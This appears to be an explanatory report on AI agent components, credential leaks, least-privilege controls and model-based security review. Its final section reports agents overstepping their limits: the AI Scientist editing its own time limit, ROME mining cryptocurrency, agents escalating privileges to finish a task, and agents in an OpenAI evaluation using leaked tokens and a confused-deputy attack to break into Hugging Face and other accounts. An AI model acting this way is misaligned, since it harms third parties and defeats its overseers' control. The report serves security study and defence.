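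A component can also use permissions that its task doesn't need. If authentication fails one night and the component creates a key, U grows to five permissions and the unused share falls to 69%, so the figure improves even though the team never approved the action. Comparing P with the team's grant avoids this problem, because 12 of the 16 permissions lie outside the grant whether or not the component uses them.

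### How secrets escape

Anyone who obtains a credential gets all its permissions, including those the component never used. Chen and colleagues studied how credentials leak in a random sample of 17,022 skills from one marketplace. They searched for credential-related words and risky code, then ran 3,156 candidates with fake credentials in a sandbox. Three of the researchers reviewed the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously and confirmed leaks in 520 (3.1% of the sample). They judged 437 of these skills negligent and 83 malicious. The initial search would miss secrets without a recognisable name or format, so the true share may be higher.

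The study found 249 cases, across 107 skills, of secrets written into the code itself. Deleting a secret from the original repository doesn't solve the problem unless the credential is also revoked, because the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies.

Any secret in a web page's code is sent to every visitor. In *Security post-mortem & suggestion*, a post on Google's AI developer forum, a physician describes building a medical app with a coding agent. According to the post, the agent put an API key into code that runs in visitors' browsers, without giving a warning, and strangers ran up about $6,700 in charges. Nobody has verified this account.

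Configuration files have the same weakness. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in public MCP configuration files, and 2,117 of them still worked when it checked. It attributes the exposure partly to official setup guides that show users how to put keys directly into these files. A coding agent that follows such a guide will put keys there too.

Printing to a log was the most common form of negligence in Chen and colleagues' sample, with 1,007 of 1,371 issues. Developers often print a value to check that their code works and forget to remove the line. In an ordinary program, the value goes to a terminal or a log file, but an agent framework usually captures the output and puts it into the model's context, so a printed access token is sent to the model provider with every later call. The token may also end up in saved transcripts, and anyone who can influence what the agent reads may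 be able to make it repeat the token.

The build-log component could leak secrets that aren't its own. Failed builds sometimes print passwords or keys, and the component reads those logs, sends them to a model and files tickets about them. If the summary in a ticket quotes a line containing a secret, everyone with access to the issue tracker can read it.

Chen and colleagues' own classification suggests that the share of affected skills that leak credentials during normal execution is lower than the 89.6% they state. Of the 520 affected skills, 283 (54%) leaked in at least two of three ordinary runs. In the other 237, the leak appeared in at most one ordinary run and otherwise only after the researchers had planted hostile instructions in material that the skill read.

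### Is AI-written code worse, or is there just more of it?

GitGuardian reports that 3.2% of public GitHub commits naming Claude Code as a co-author in 2025 leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The 3.2% doesn't match the monthly figures in the same report, which peak at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August and fall to 13 in December, about the same as for human commits. More than a quarter of the year's Claude Code commits came in December, so the average for the year should be at most about 2.6%. The headline figure is either too high or measures something different.

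Commit size explains some of the gap in leak rates. For much of the year, commits made with Claude Code had about twice as many lines as human commits, so the difference per line was small even at the August peak, when the Claude Code leak rate was 2.4 times the human rate. The human group may also include AI-assisted commits whose authors left out the co-author line.

Counting by pull request reverses the result. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) searched the code added in 8,933 pull requests for patterns that look like hardcoded credentials. They appeared in 0.9% of pull requests by five coding agents and 2.2% of those by people. Claude Code was again the exception at 3.3%, but that is only about 8 of 241 pull requests, which were typically almost ten times as long as human ones. The data end in July 2025 and cover only repositories with more than 100 stars, where developers may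 be more careful. Pattern matching also can't show whether a credential is real.

Chen and colleagues found signs of AI assistance in the history of 72% of the cases where skills had hardcoded credentials, and suggest that coding assistants spread insecure habits. The figure supports this only if those signs are less common among skills without hardcoded credentials. If about 72% of all skills show them, AI assistance is not associated with hardcoded credentials.

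There is stronger evidence that leaked secrets increased because of more commits than because of worse code. GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. The number of commits grew by 43% over the same period, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%.

In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) had 12 model configurations write cloud infrastructure code for 100 scenarios, then ran the same three scanners on that code and on 634 templates written by people. For files of similar size, the models' code had 3.2 to 3.9 times as many security findings per resource. The gap was largest, at 4.9 times, in files that declared only one resource, which reviewers may well skim because they look simple.

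This result is weaker than it first appears. In 52 of the 100 scenarios, the prompt asked for something insecure, such as a port open to the internet, although every configuration still did worse than the human templates when these scenarios were excluded. Only 15 scenarios left security entirely to the model. The human templates came from published repositories, where their authors had probably revised them, while the models had one attempt and no review. Most of the generated files would have failed a validity check. The ratio also covers every kind of finding, and only 7% of findings fall in the scanners' identity and access category, so the study provides little direct evidence that models write overly broad access policies.

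Differences between agents' code and human code may shrink once developers have chosen what to submit. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) matched 2,645 pull requests by agents with human ones from the same repositories. They found that 10.4% of the agents' pull requests and 10.3% of the human ones introduced at least one wasteful setting, such as an oversized machine. The comparison suggests that the two groups are similar in planned consumption, but it doesn't measure access. Across the whole dataset, agents' pull requests were about four times as large as human ones, so reviewers of generated infrastructure code have more to read.

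### How METR lost a key

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models, described how an outsider stole one of its API keys. In March 2026, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud machine through a web dashboard that was "vibe-coded", meaning an AI had written most of it from prompts. The dashboard should have admitted only people who logged in with Google, but a flaw silently disabled the login check and left the dashboard open to the internet for several days.

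The attacker found the dashboard and asked an agent for its API key. They also added an SSH key, which let them log in to the machine later. Over three weeks, they used about $600,000 worth of model credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

The attacker had acquired two credentials, but METR's records could show the theft only as consumption. The calls came from METR's account with a valid key, and an inventory of keys at the provider would not have shown the copy. METR was used to large evaluations and strange rate-limit errors, and its internal dashboard didn't show everyone the data on rate-limited requests. No bill arrived because the credits were free, and this kind of key couldn't be given a spending limit.

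The key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to METR's sensitive data or to its credentials for unreleased models. This fairly narrow scope did not limit how much the attacker could use the public models.

METR's security consultant confirmed the findings. METR has since tightened its rules on using its credentials on personal machines, shortened the lifetime of credentials, started monitoring keys for unusual use and added spending alerts where possible.

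### Credentials that expire or can only get narrower

If an access token expires after an hour, a person who finds it in a ticket the next morning can't use it. But the component then needs a way to get a new token for each run, and if it uses a permanent key for this, that key can leak too. GitGuardian recommends that the platform running the component confirm its identity instead, so that it needs no permanent secret. Somebody has to set up and maintain that system, and a run that lasts longer than its token can fail halfway.

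Such a failure would prompt the build-log component to create another API key. A token with the right to create keys also lets its holder turn an hour of access into permanent access, so the team should remove that right before shortening the token's lifetime.

Token exchange gives each sub-agent its own credential. The component sends its token to an authorisation server and requests another with a smaller scope, for example one that can only request summaries. An OAuth extension standardised this procedure in 2020. The new token can identify both the original user and the program acting for them, which makes audit logs more useful. But each exchange adds a network request, and the server has to be available whenever a sub-agent starts. Under the standard, the server's policy determines what the new token may do, so a reviewer has to check that the server does not widen the scope.

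Macaroons are credentials that the holder can narrow without asking a server. Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced them in *Macaroons* (2014). They rely on a function H that turns a key and a text into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work out the key from the code. Suppose the issue tracker has a secret key K and issues a macaroon to the component. Each new condition produces a new code from the previous one:

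- s₀ = H(K, "macaroon 17")
- s₁ = H(s₀, "only create tickets")
- s₂ = H(s₁, "only until 03:00")

The component keeps s₁ and gives a sub-agent the full text with s₂. The sub-agent can add a condition by computing s₃. It can't remove the time limit, because that would require s₁, which it can't recover from s₂. When the sub-agent sends a request, the tracker recomputes the codes from K, compares the last one with the one it received, and checks that the request meets every condition.

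Macaroons work only with a service that accepts them and recognizes each of their conditions. Anyone who copies a macaroon can use it within its conditions. Macaroons also don't divide a budget. If eight sub-agents each have a macaroon with the condition "spend at most $2", together they can spend $16 unless the service keeps a running total for all of them.

### Keeping the secret away from the component

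A broker is a program that holds a credential and makes requests on a component's behalf. For example, to post a ticket, the component calls the broker, which adds the access token and sends the request to the tracker. The token never enters the component's code, its logs or the model's context, so it can't leak from any of them. A gateway that holds the real API key for model calls works the same way.

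The component can still use the credential through the broker. If METR's agent had used a broker, the attacker couldn't have copied the key, but could still have sent requests through the machine while they had access to it. A broker therefore needs a budget, a list of permitted operations, and a way to check who is making each request so that it doesn't become a confused deputy.

Many MCP servers act as brokers of this kind, because they connect agents to services that need credentials. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found 7,973 such servers on the internet, 40.55% of which offered their tools without authentication. Some of these tools probably give access only to public information, but if a server adds a private credential to each request, a stranger can use that credential without seeing it.

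Collecting credentials in one place also makes a mistake there more harmful. GitGuardian's researchers found a flaw in Smithery, a company that hosts MCP servers, which exposed a single over-privileged token. With that token, an attacker could have run code on more than 3,000 servers and reached the keys of thousands of customers.

### Trimming a policy from its logs

A team can also start with a broad policy and remove the permissions the component doesn't use. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) describes AWS's Access Analyzer, which shows when an identity last used a permission and can generate a narrower policy from recent activity. After 30 ordinary nights, the build-log component would keep 4 of its 16 permissions and lose the right to create keys.

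Like the policies that GoLeash learns, the generated policy reflects only what happened during recording. It can be too strict if a quarterly job is missing from the logs, and someone may respond to the resulting access-denied error by restoring the wildcard. It can also be too broad, because a single authentication failure in those 30 nights would make the new policy allow key creation. A person therefore needs to compare the policy with the grant before applying it.

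Yeboah-Duako and Datta point out that trimming permissions based on logs requires first running the component with its excess permissions. Their tool, PrivLess, avoids this by working out the necessary permissions from the source code, though it misses the same things as other static analysis. In one application, five functions shared a policy with six database permissions, and each function needed only one of them, so the tool could remove 83% of each function's permissions before deployment.

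Any single policy for a component has to cover all of its tasks. As *SkillScope* (2026) explains, a skill that collects details of the user's computer and sends them to a server may do what one user asked for but far more than another wanted. Restricting permissions for each task would fix this, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that task boundaries can be ambiguous. It recommends judging such controls not only by the attacks they prevent but also by their wrongful refusals, the delay they add and the work they cause for users.

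## How well do language models detect resource leaks and privilege escalation in review?

A language model reviewing the build-log component might find a log file that the code opens and never closes, or a credential that lets the component create keys. To find the unclosed file, the model has to follow every path from the line that opens the file to the point where the function ends. It has to know what the team meant to allow before it can judge the credential, and that information is often missing from the code.

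### Leaks: following every path

A leak in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, shows how easily a code path can be missed. One function allocates memory for a data structure called a policy tree and frees it on one early exit, but not on another that is taken only if the tree is both "explicit" and "empty". In *Finding Memory Leaks in C/C++ Programs via Neuro-Symbolic Augmented Static Analysis*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran 9.8 billion automatically generated test cases in 24 hours without triggering the leak. Ordinary tests don't help much either, because leaks seldom make a test fail (*Repairing Leaks in Resource Wrappers*, 2025).

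*Boosting Static Resource Leak Detection via LLM-based Resource-Oriented Intention Inference* (2023) describes InferROI, an early attempt to combine a language model with static analysis. GPT-4 labelled the lines that acquire a resource, release it or check whether it is still open. An ordinary algorithm then followed each path through the code, adding one for every acquisition and subtracting one for every release. If a path ended above zero, the algorithm reported a leak, unless a check showed that the resource wasn't open on that path. InferROI found 62.5% of 784 leaks from Java projects and wrongly flagged 19.5% of the repaired versions. These numbers are dated, but later tools still divide the work in a similar way.

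In *RepoAudit* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads one function at a time and records where each value goes, and the tool uses these records to choose which function the model reads next. In tests on 15 projects, 40 of the tool's 51 reports were correct (78%), including 13 of its 16 memory leak reports.

An independent comparison by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, gave very different results. They tested several tools on known leaks in real projects, 50 from each of two classes in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software defects. CWE-401 covers memory that a program fails to free, and CWE-772 covers other resources it fails to release, such as files and connections. The table includes CodeQL, a static analyser that searches code with prewritten queries, and two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's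 Claude Code.

| Tool | Model | CWE-401 leaks found (C and C++) | Precision | CWE-772 leaks found (Java) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 of 50 | 40% | 45 of 50 | 42% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 34 of 50 | 42% | 39 of 50 | 52% |
| InferROI | GPT-5.4 | Not tested | – | 33 of 50 | 21% |
| RepoAudit | GPT-5.4 | 0 of 50 | No reports | Not tested | – |
| CodeQL | None | 3 of 50 | 14% | 5 of 50 | 10 reports, half correct |

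The precision figures are probably too low, because warnings about real but unrecorded leaks counted as false positives. The agents' recall figures may be too high, because the leaks came from public collections that the models could have seen in training.

RepoAudit found nothing because it recognised only a short list of common functions that allocate memory, while large projects usually write their own. When Li and colleagues gave the tools a complete list of each project's allocating and freeing functions, RepoAudit found 24 of the 50 memory leaks and CodeQL found 28. Codex's count rose to 45 and Claude Code's to 48. Without the list, both agents missed a leak in a file of more than 17,000 lines because neither recognised that `nlmsg_new` allocates memory. Agents also make mistakes about execution paths. In one case, Claude Code judged a function safe because it frees the memory near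 the end, although an early exit skips that line.

Huang and colleagues built a system called MemHint that produces such a list automatically:

1. Gemini 3 Flash labels each function as allocating memory, freeing it or neither.
2. A solver discards labels that don't hold on any possible path through the function.
3. CodeQL and a second analyser, Meta's Infer, search the project using the remaining labels.
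4. The solver discards warnings about paths that the program can never take.
5. Gemini 3.1 Pro judges the warnings that are left.

In seven large C and C++ projects, MemHint found 52 leaks, of which 49 have been confirmed or fixed. CodeQL alone found 19 and Infer alone found 3. Nobody knows how many leaks the projects contain, so these counts don't measure recall. The solver's check cut CodeQL's 4,595 warnings to 631, and the model's check cut those to 72, of which 42 were real. Of Infer's final 64 warnings, 31 were real.

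The researchers also checked 50 warnings that the model had rejected and found no real leaks among them. This is encouraging, but with a sample of 50, the error rate could still be as high as about 6%. At that rate, the model would have missed about 70 real leaks among the roughly 1,200 warnings it rejected.

The same approach might catch some acquisitions. An analyser could treat starting a cloud machine as acquiring a resource and shutting it down as releasing it, then look for paths on which a component leaves the machine running. None of these studies tried this, and none covers CWE-400, the broader class of uncontrolled resource consumption, which includes loops without a limit.

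### Privilege escalation: knowing what was supposed to be allowed

A web application that lets any logged-in user read any invoice by entering its number has a serious flaw if invoices are private, but the same code would be correct if they were shared documents. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why no general rule can find such flaws.

One test used 30 published access-control flaws from 25 web applications. CodeQL found none of them. Semgrep, a pattern-matching tool, produced 6,398 warnings but also found none of the flaws. An agent running on MiniMax-2.5, an open-weight model, found 3. It could take up to 200 turns per application but used 59 on average, usually stopping because it treated the job as finished.

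The same model found 19 of the flaws when the researchers' system, ABSENTIA, directed its reading. ABSENTIA first lists every route, meaning every address where the application accepts requests. In a second step, the model must write down what the code for each route should guarantee and describe a request that would break that guarantee. Going through every route accounts for nearly all the improvement, since the model found 18 flaws without the second step. The second step cut the average number of reports per application from 119 to 77.

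About half of these reports seem to be correct. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed 51% of a sample, and a human security reviewer confirmed 42% of a smaller sample. In two of the 19 successes, ABSENTIA also reported the flaw in the repaired version, so it probably had not identified the actual problem.

For generated components, this suggests asking a model about each credential and each sensitive operation in turn, instead of asking whether there are any problems. These applications had a median of 220 routes, and a component is usually much smaller, so a complete list should be feasible.

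*Detecting Privilege Escalation in Polyglot Microservices via Agentic Program Analysis* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes an application that checks whether a user may change roles but not which role the user requests, so any user who passes the check can become an administrator. The paper's system, NEO, has a language model (Claude Sonnet 3.7) search the code with CodeQL and follow a request from one service to the next. NEO found 17 of 20 known flaws and raised 4 false alarms, for a recall of 85% and a precision of 81%. The 20 include two flaws that NEO itself discovered during the evaluation, so it found 15 of the 18 that other people had reported.

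NEO's results also show why a fixed list of sensitive operations is too narrow. When the researchers restricted NEO to standard operations such as network, database and file access, it found 14 of 42 flaws instead of 39. The vocabularies used for capability inference have a similar gap. In four of its 12 false alarms, NEO missed a check that protected the operation, sometimes because the check was in a configuration file or an external service.

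These experiments concern services that let their users do too much. The results are relevant because a generated component could use such a service as a confused deputy, but they don't measure whether a model can tell that a component exceeds its own grant. The build-log team's grant isn't in the component's code, so a model that receives only the code has to guess what the grant allows.

A model can also accept a check that does nothing. *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026) describes a flaw in a business-intelligence platform that allowed unauthorised deletions. When asked to find authorisation flaws in the code, the model reported none. When asked whether the code restricted deletion, it pointed to a condition that restricted nothing. The paper also cites evidence that models' verdicts change between runs and that models flag repaired code. Verdicts can depend on variable names, which don't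 affect what the code does, and may well depend on comments too.

There is less evidence about the three CWE classes closest to excess authority: CWE-250 (running with unnecessary privileges), CWE-269 (managing privileges wrongly) and CWE-732 (setting the wrong permissions on an important resource). *Distilling Lightweight Language Models for C/C++ Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that further training improved some models' detection of permission defects, but it groups CWE-269 with five other classes. None of these studies gives separate results for any of these three classes.

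*Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (2026) found that a guided prompt made models substantially better at detecting security problems in infrastructure files. But a model can't check a file against the number of machines the team approved unless somebody includes that number in the prompt.

None of these studies measures how accurately models review cloud policies. A solver can determine exactly whether a policy permits an action, so a team doesn't need a model for that. A model is probably more useful for working out which actions the task requires.

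### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 20 of 1,000 components contain a privilege escalation, and a model catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the other 980. It would raise 16 true alarms and 98 false ones, so only about 14% of its alarms would be correct.

If p is the share of components with an escalation, s the share of those that the reviewer catches, and f the share of harmless components that it wrongly flags, then the share of alarms that are real is

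ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

In this example, f would have to fall from 10% to about 1.6% for half the alarms to be real. Raising s to 100% would hardly help, because only 20 of the 118 alarms (17%) would be real.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common the problem is. Yeboah-Duako and Datta found unneeded permissions that would allow privilege escalation in 18.8% of the cloud applications they studied. At that rate, the same reviewer would raise about 150 true alarms and 81 false ones, so 65% of its alarms would be real.

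High precision is weak evidence that a tool can detect a defect when that defect is very common. *TerraProbe* (2026) cites a survey in which 84.5% of Terraform repositories granted administrator rights by default. A tool that flagged every repository in the survey without reading it would have 84.5% precision.

The base rate of leaks may explain much of InferROI's poor performance outside its original tests. In the test on 784 Java leaks, half the code samples contained a leak, and 76% of InferROI's alarms were correct. When Li and colleagues ran it with the same model on three current Java projects, it produced 979 warnings, and about 96% of those they sampled were false. Even if its detection and false alarm rates stayed the same as in the original test, precision would fall this far if only about 1.2% of the code samples contained a leak.

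Codex had a much lower share of false alarms than Claude Code on current projects. Codex issued 17 leak warnings across three C and C++ projects and three Java ones, and 14 of them appeared to be real. Claude Code issued 28, of which 9 appeared to be real. Codex itself judged which warnings were real, so it could have favoured its own. However, people checked up to five warnings of each verdict for every tool and project, which should have covered almost all of Codex's. Across all the warnings people checked, Codex's verdicts were right 94% of the time.

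### When does a second reviewer help?

A second reviewer adds information only if it makes different mistakes from the first. The table extends the example of 1,000 components to two reviewers that each catch 80% of escalations and wrongly flag 10% of harmless components.

| Arrangement | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Escalations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 16 | 98 | 14% | 4 |
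| Independent errors, either can raise an alarm | 19 | 186 | 9% | 1 |
| Independent errors, both must agree | 13 | 10 | 57% | 7 |
| Identical errors | 16 | 98 | 14% | 4 |

Real reviewers are partly independent of each other, but repeated runs of one model seem closer to identical. Duarte and colleagues ran ABSENTIA five times on each of their eight smallest applications. A single run found 68% of the flaws on average, and all five together found 75%. No run found the two flaws that the first run was most likely to miss permanently.

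Using a different model helps somewhat more. When Claude Sonnet 5 replaced MiniMax-2.5 in reading the 27 flawed routes that ABSENTIA had located, it found 22 of the flaws instead of 19. It missed one that MiniMax-2.5 had found, so together they found 23. Neither could find the three flaws on routes missing from ABSENTIA's list.

Models from different companies can fail for the same reason. In the comparison by Li, Jiang and colleagues, Codex and Claude Code found many of the same defects. Most of the C and C++ defects that either agent missed involved a function whose role it hadn't identified or code that it never examined. Both agents searched the files in similar ways, so running both wouldn't fix this.

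Combining different methods may work better. In MemHint, CodeQL found 42 leaks and Infer found 31, but only 21 were found by both. Both analysers relied on the same model's labels, so both could miss a leak if the model failed to recognise a function that allocates memory.

A model may also be more lenient towards code written by a model of its own family, but none of these studies tested this. Using a reviewer from a different company is an easy precaution, although the overlap between Codex and Claude Code suggests that it won't make the errors independent.

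### Dividing the work

| Reviewer | What it sees well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | Many paths through the code, and exact permissions in a policy | Functions it has no label for, instructions in prose, and what the team intended |
| Language model | The purpose of unfamiliar functions, and links between code, prose and configuration | Files it never opens, rare paths, and checks that only look effective |
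| Person | What the team granted and why | Details, especially after many similar alarms |

To detect leaks, a language model can label the project's own functions, an analyser can follow the code paths, and a model can sort the remaining warnings. Repairs can also combine analysis with a model. *Repairing Leaks in Resource Wrappers* describes a system at Uber in which static analysis finds leaks in Java services and a model rewrites the code so that it closes the resource automatically.

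*Suspected Until Inspected* lets a model flag any access to data as needing protection, but only a formally verified check can clear that access as safe. A team could review generated components for privilege escalation the same way. If a solver proves that the component's cloud role can't create keys, nobody has to investigate that permission further. If the role can create keys, a model can point to the code that uses the permission, and a person can compare that code with the grant. The model's opinion that the permission looks harmless wouldn't be enough to approve it.

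People are the scarcest reviewers, and their attention may wear out. In the one-reviewer example, a person who checks every alarm sees about six false alarms for each real one. At 15 minutes each, checking all 114 would take 28.5 hours. The 93% approval rate for one coding agent's permission prompts is consistent with approval fatigue, as is the rise in approvals without comment at the company He and colleagues studied. But neither figure measures how often people approved something they should have refused.

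A specific question probably makes better use of a person's time than a general warning. Someone who knows what permissions the component was granted can answer "Should this component be able to create API keys?" in a few seconds, but would have to investigate a warning like "This component may have excessive permissions."

There is little evidence on commercial review products. Li, Jiang and colleagues tested two, Codex and Claude Code, but had them search whole projects rather than comment on a proposed change. *RepoAudit* reports tests of Amazon's code-review service CodeGuru, which didn't support leak detection. For two other kinds of memory defect, CodeGuru raised 18 false alarms and no true ones.

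None of these experiments used generated agent components. Most components are small, which should make them easier to review than the projects in the tests, because the defects the agents missed tended to be in larger files. But a component's authority depends more on credentials, prose and cloud settings, which these tests mostly left out. The skill scanners discussed earlier read prose, but their accuracy figures cover malicious skills, not accidental excess.

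A team can test its own reviewer by altering copies of components the team has already approved. One copy might contain an unneeded credential, and another might leave a file open after an error. As in Duarte and colleagues' paired scoring, the reviewer gets credit only if it flags the problem in the altered copy but not in the original. Mixing a few of these copies into the normal review queue would also show how often people approve them.

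## What have AI agents acquired without being authorised to?

In documented cases, agents have obtained things that nobody had granted them, often after their task ran into an obstacle. The build-log component follows the same pattern when it creates a new key because authentication has failed. The METR case is different because a human stole the API key.

### Early cases: running time and processors

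*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024) describes a system in which a language model proposes machine-learning experiments, writes and runs the code, and drafts a paper on the results. When experiments ran past the researchers' time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. In another run, the code kept starting new copies of itself until somebody intervened. Extending the limit is an acquisition only if the researchers meant to stop the system from changing it; otherwise it resembles a Linux process raising its own soft limit.

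In a more serious case, a team at Alibaba trained a coding agent called ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a good score. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that a firewall raised alarms about traffic from the training servers, some of which looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an intruder or a configuration mistake, but their training logs showed that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. They concluded that the agent had diverted graphics processors to mining and opened a connection to an outside machine, although no task included instructions to do either.

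The account rests on the team's own reading of its logs. It is also unclear how much of this was acquisition. If the agent already had access to the processors, mining on them was consumption for an unauthorised purpose rather than acquisition. The outside connection and any coins that somebody could later spend are clearer examples of acquisition.

### The July 2026 evaluation at OpenAI

The largest documented case began with ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a secret text, called a flag, as proof. Starting on July 7, 2026, OpenAI ran these tasks with tens of thousands of agents, switching off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents had no direct internet access and were supposed to work alone, but they could install software from an internal package server.

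Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, there were 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents stuck on such tasks began to explore the package server and found that they could leave messages there for one another. Ninety-three percent of the tasks they discussed were among those 198.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

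The agents first acquired internet access through the package server, which was allowed to fetch software from outside. They exploited a previously unknown flaw to make the server send other requests for them, which is known as a confused deputy attack.

On July 10, an agent found Hugging Face users' access tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. OpenAI counts 14 tokens, all with write permission, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working credentials.

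The agents used these tokens and several flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for the company's website. They gained administrator-level control of one group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected the company's own credentials for its cloud services, private network, code repositories and internal messaging.

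Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone had identified the source, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. According to a later account in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the customer content accessed consisted of five datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar benchmark, CyberGym. Most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune (2026).

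### The accounts at four other services

In a July 28 update, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts at four other services. They used one account to relay requests and stage material, and another to store data. They only read from the remaining two, which played no part in the attack. OpenAI also mentioned a few accounts that agents had entered during other evaluations.

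The update doesn't name the services, but two of the accounts resemble accounts described in the later technical report. One is a storage account at a company the report calls Organization 1. The agents found the account's credentials in a public archive and kept attack files and further credentials there from July 9 to 13.

The other is a sandbox that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had set up to run CyberGym. The sandbox accepted requests without a login, and the agents took control of it through a flaw in the customer's program. If this sandbox was the relay, "exposed credentials" does not fully describe how the agents got in. Modal's own infrastructure was not at fault, according to a statement in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

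The agents also tried to open new accounts at Hugging Face. OpenAI told the METR team that it had seen no successful attempt. The agents did create accounts on OpenAI's own package server, and responders later removed 22 that had administrator rights.

### Smaller acquisitions during training

Agents had made similar acquisitions in training before July, on tasks unrelated to hacking. In May, an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, and used a Hugging Face user's exposed access token to search for it. Later that month, other agents found six exposed tokens, created a repository with them and set up a small program on Hugging Face that relayed their web requests. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July attack.

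Another agent had to publish a post on a test website and make the post's "updated" time show a particular value, but the website's interface had no way to set it. The agent found that its browser was running with administrator rights, used them to give itself the same rights, and changed the time. It received a positive reward, which can make such behavior more likely in later tasks. OpenAI's review found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model.

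These cases resemble the build-log component more than the Hugging Face attack does. In each, the task depended on something that was missing, and the agent acquired access to work around its absence.

### How the attack came to light

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before July 11, when the agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run didn't need to stop.

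The agents' traffic then brought down the package server on July 4. Responders found an unauthorised account and signs of administrator-level control. They rebuilt the server and allowed the evaluations to resume on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents only after another alarm on July 19 about unusual requests involving identities and permissions. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from the Organization 1 account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion.

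OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI made this judgement after studying the incident and learning what to look for.

### Answer keys or the scorer?

Accounts differ on why the agents broke into Hugging Face. In its first statement, OpenAI said they did so to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked.

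Their explanation is that the agents already had the answers. Within hours of setting up the main message board, agents had worked out from public information how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the benchmark's paper, and believed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They hoped that records of other runs, stored at Hugging Face, would show them how to get past this check.

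OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that none of the agents' efforts improved their scores. It describes the agents' concern about the scorer, but still calls the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident. Both explanations could be right, since hundreds of agents took part and may have had different aims.

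The METR team's evidence is stronger than OpenAI's word alone, because the team had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. But most of these were too long for people to read in full. The team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although that model had taken part in the attack, and the team could not rule out errors or deliberate deception by the model. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the team's report, though the team states that the report notes any omission important to its conclusions.

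Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. One wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but access can be unauthorised even if no harm is intended. Schneier asks why OpenAI hasn't faced charges under US computer-fraud law, and compares the case to the Morris worm, an experiment that spread across the early internet in 1988.

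### Sorting the acquisitions

The four tests for separating consumption from acquisition give clear results for most of what the agents obtained in July, but less clear results for the two earlier cases.

| What the agent obtained | Kind | Did a ceiling move? | Did it persist? | Who held it? | Did agents pass it on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist's longer time limit | Running time | Only if the edited limit was the one in force | As long as the edited code | The experiment | No |
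| ROME's mining | Compute | Not if the agent already had the processors | Only any coins it earned | Unclear | Unclear |
| Hugging Face users' and company credentials | Credentials | Yes, they opened other people's systems | Until someone revoked them | Any agent with a copy | Yes |
| Modal customer's sandbox | Compute | Yes, it added a machine outside OpenAI | Until Modal or its customer cut off access | Agents that knew the way in | Yes |
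| Administrator accounts on the package server | Accounts | Yes, they carried wider rights | Until OpenAI removed them | Agents with the login | Yes |

On July 19, agents running on a different model found secret material that earlier agents had left on the package server. They used it to regain administrator access without repeating the original break-in. Later that day, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's own credential store and created publicly reachable network equipment in its cloud account.

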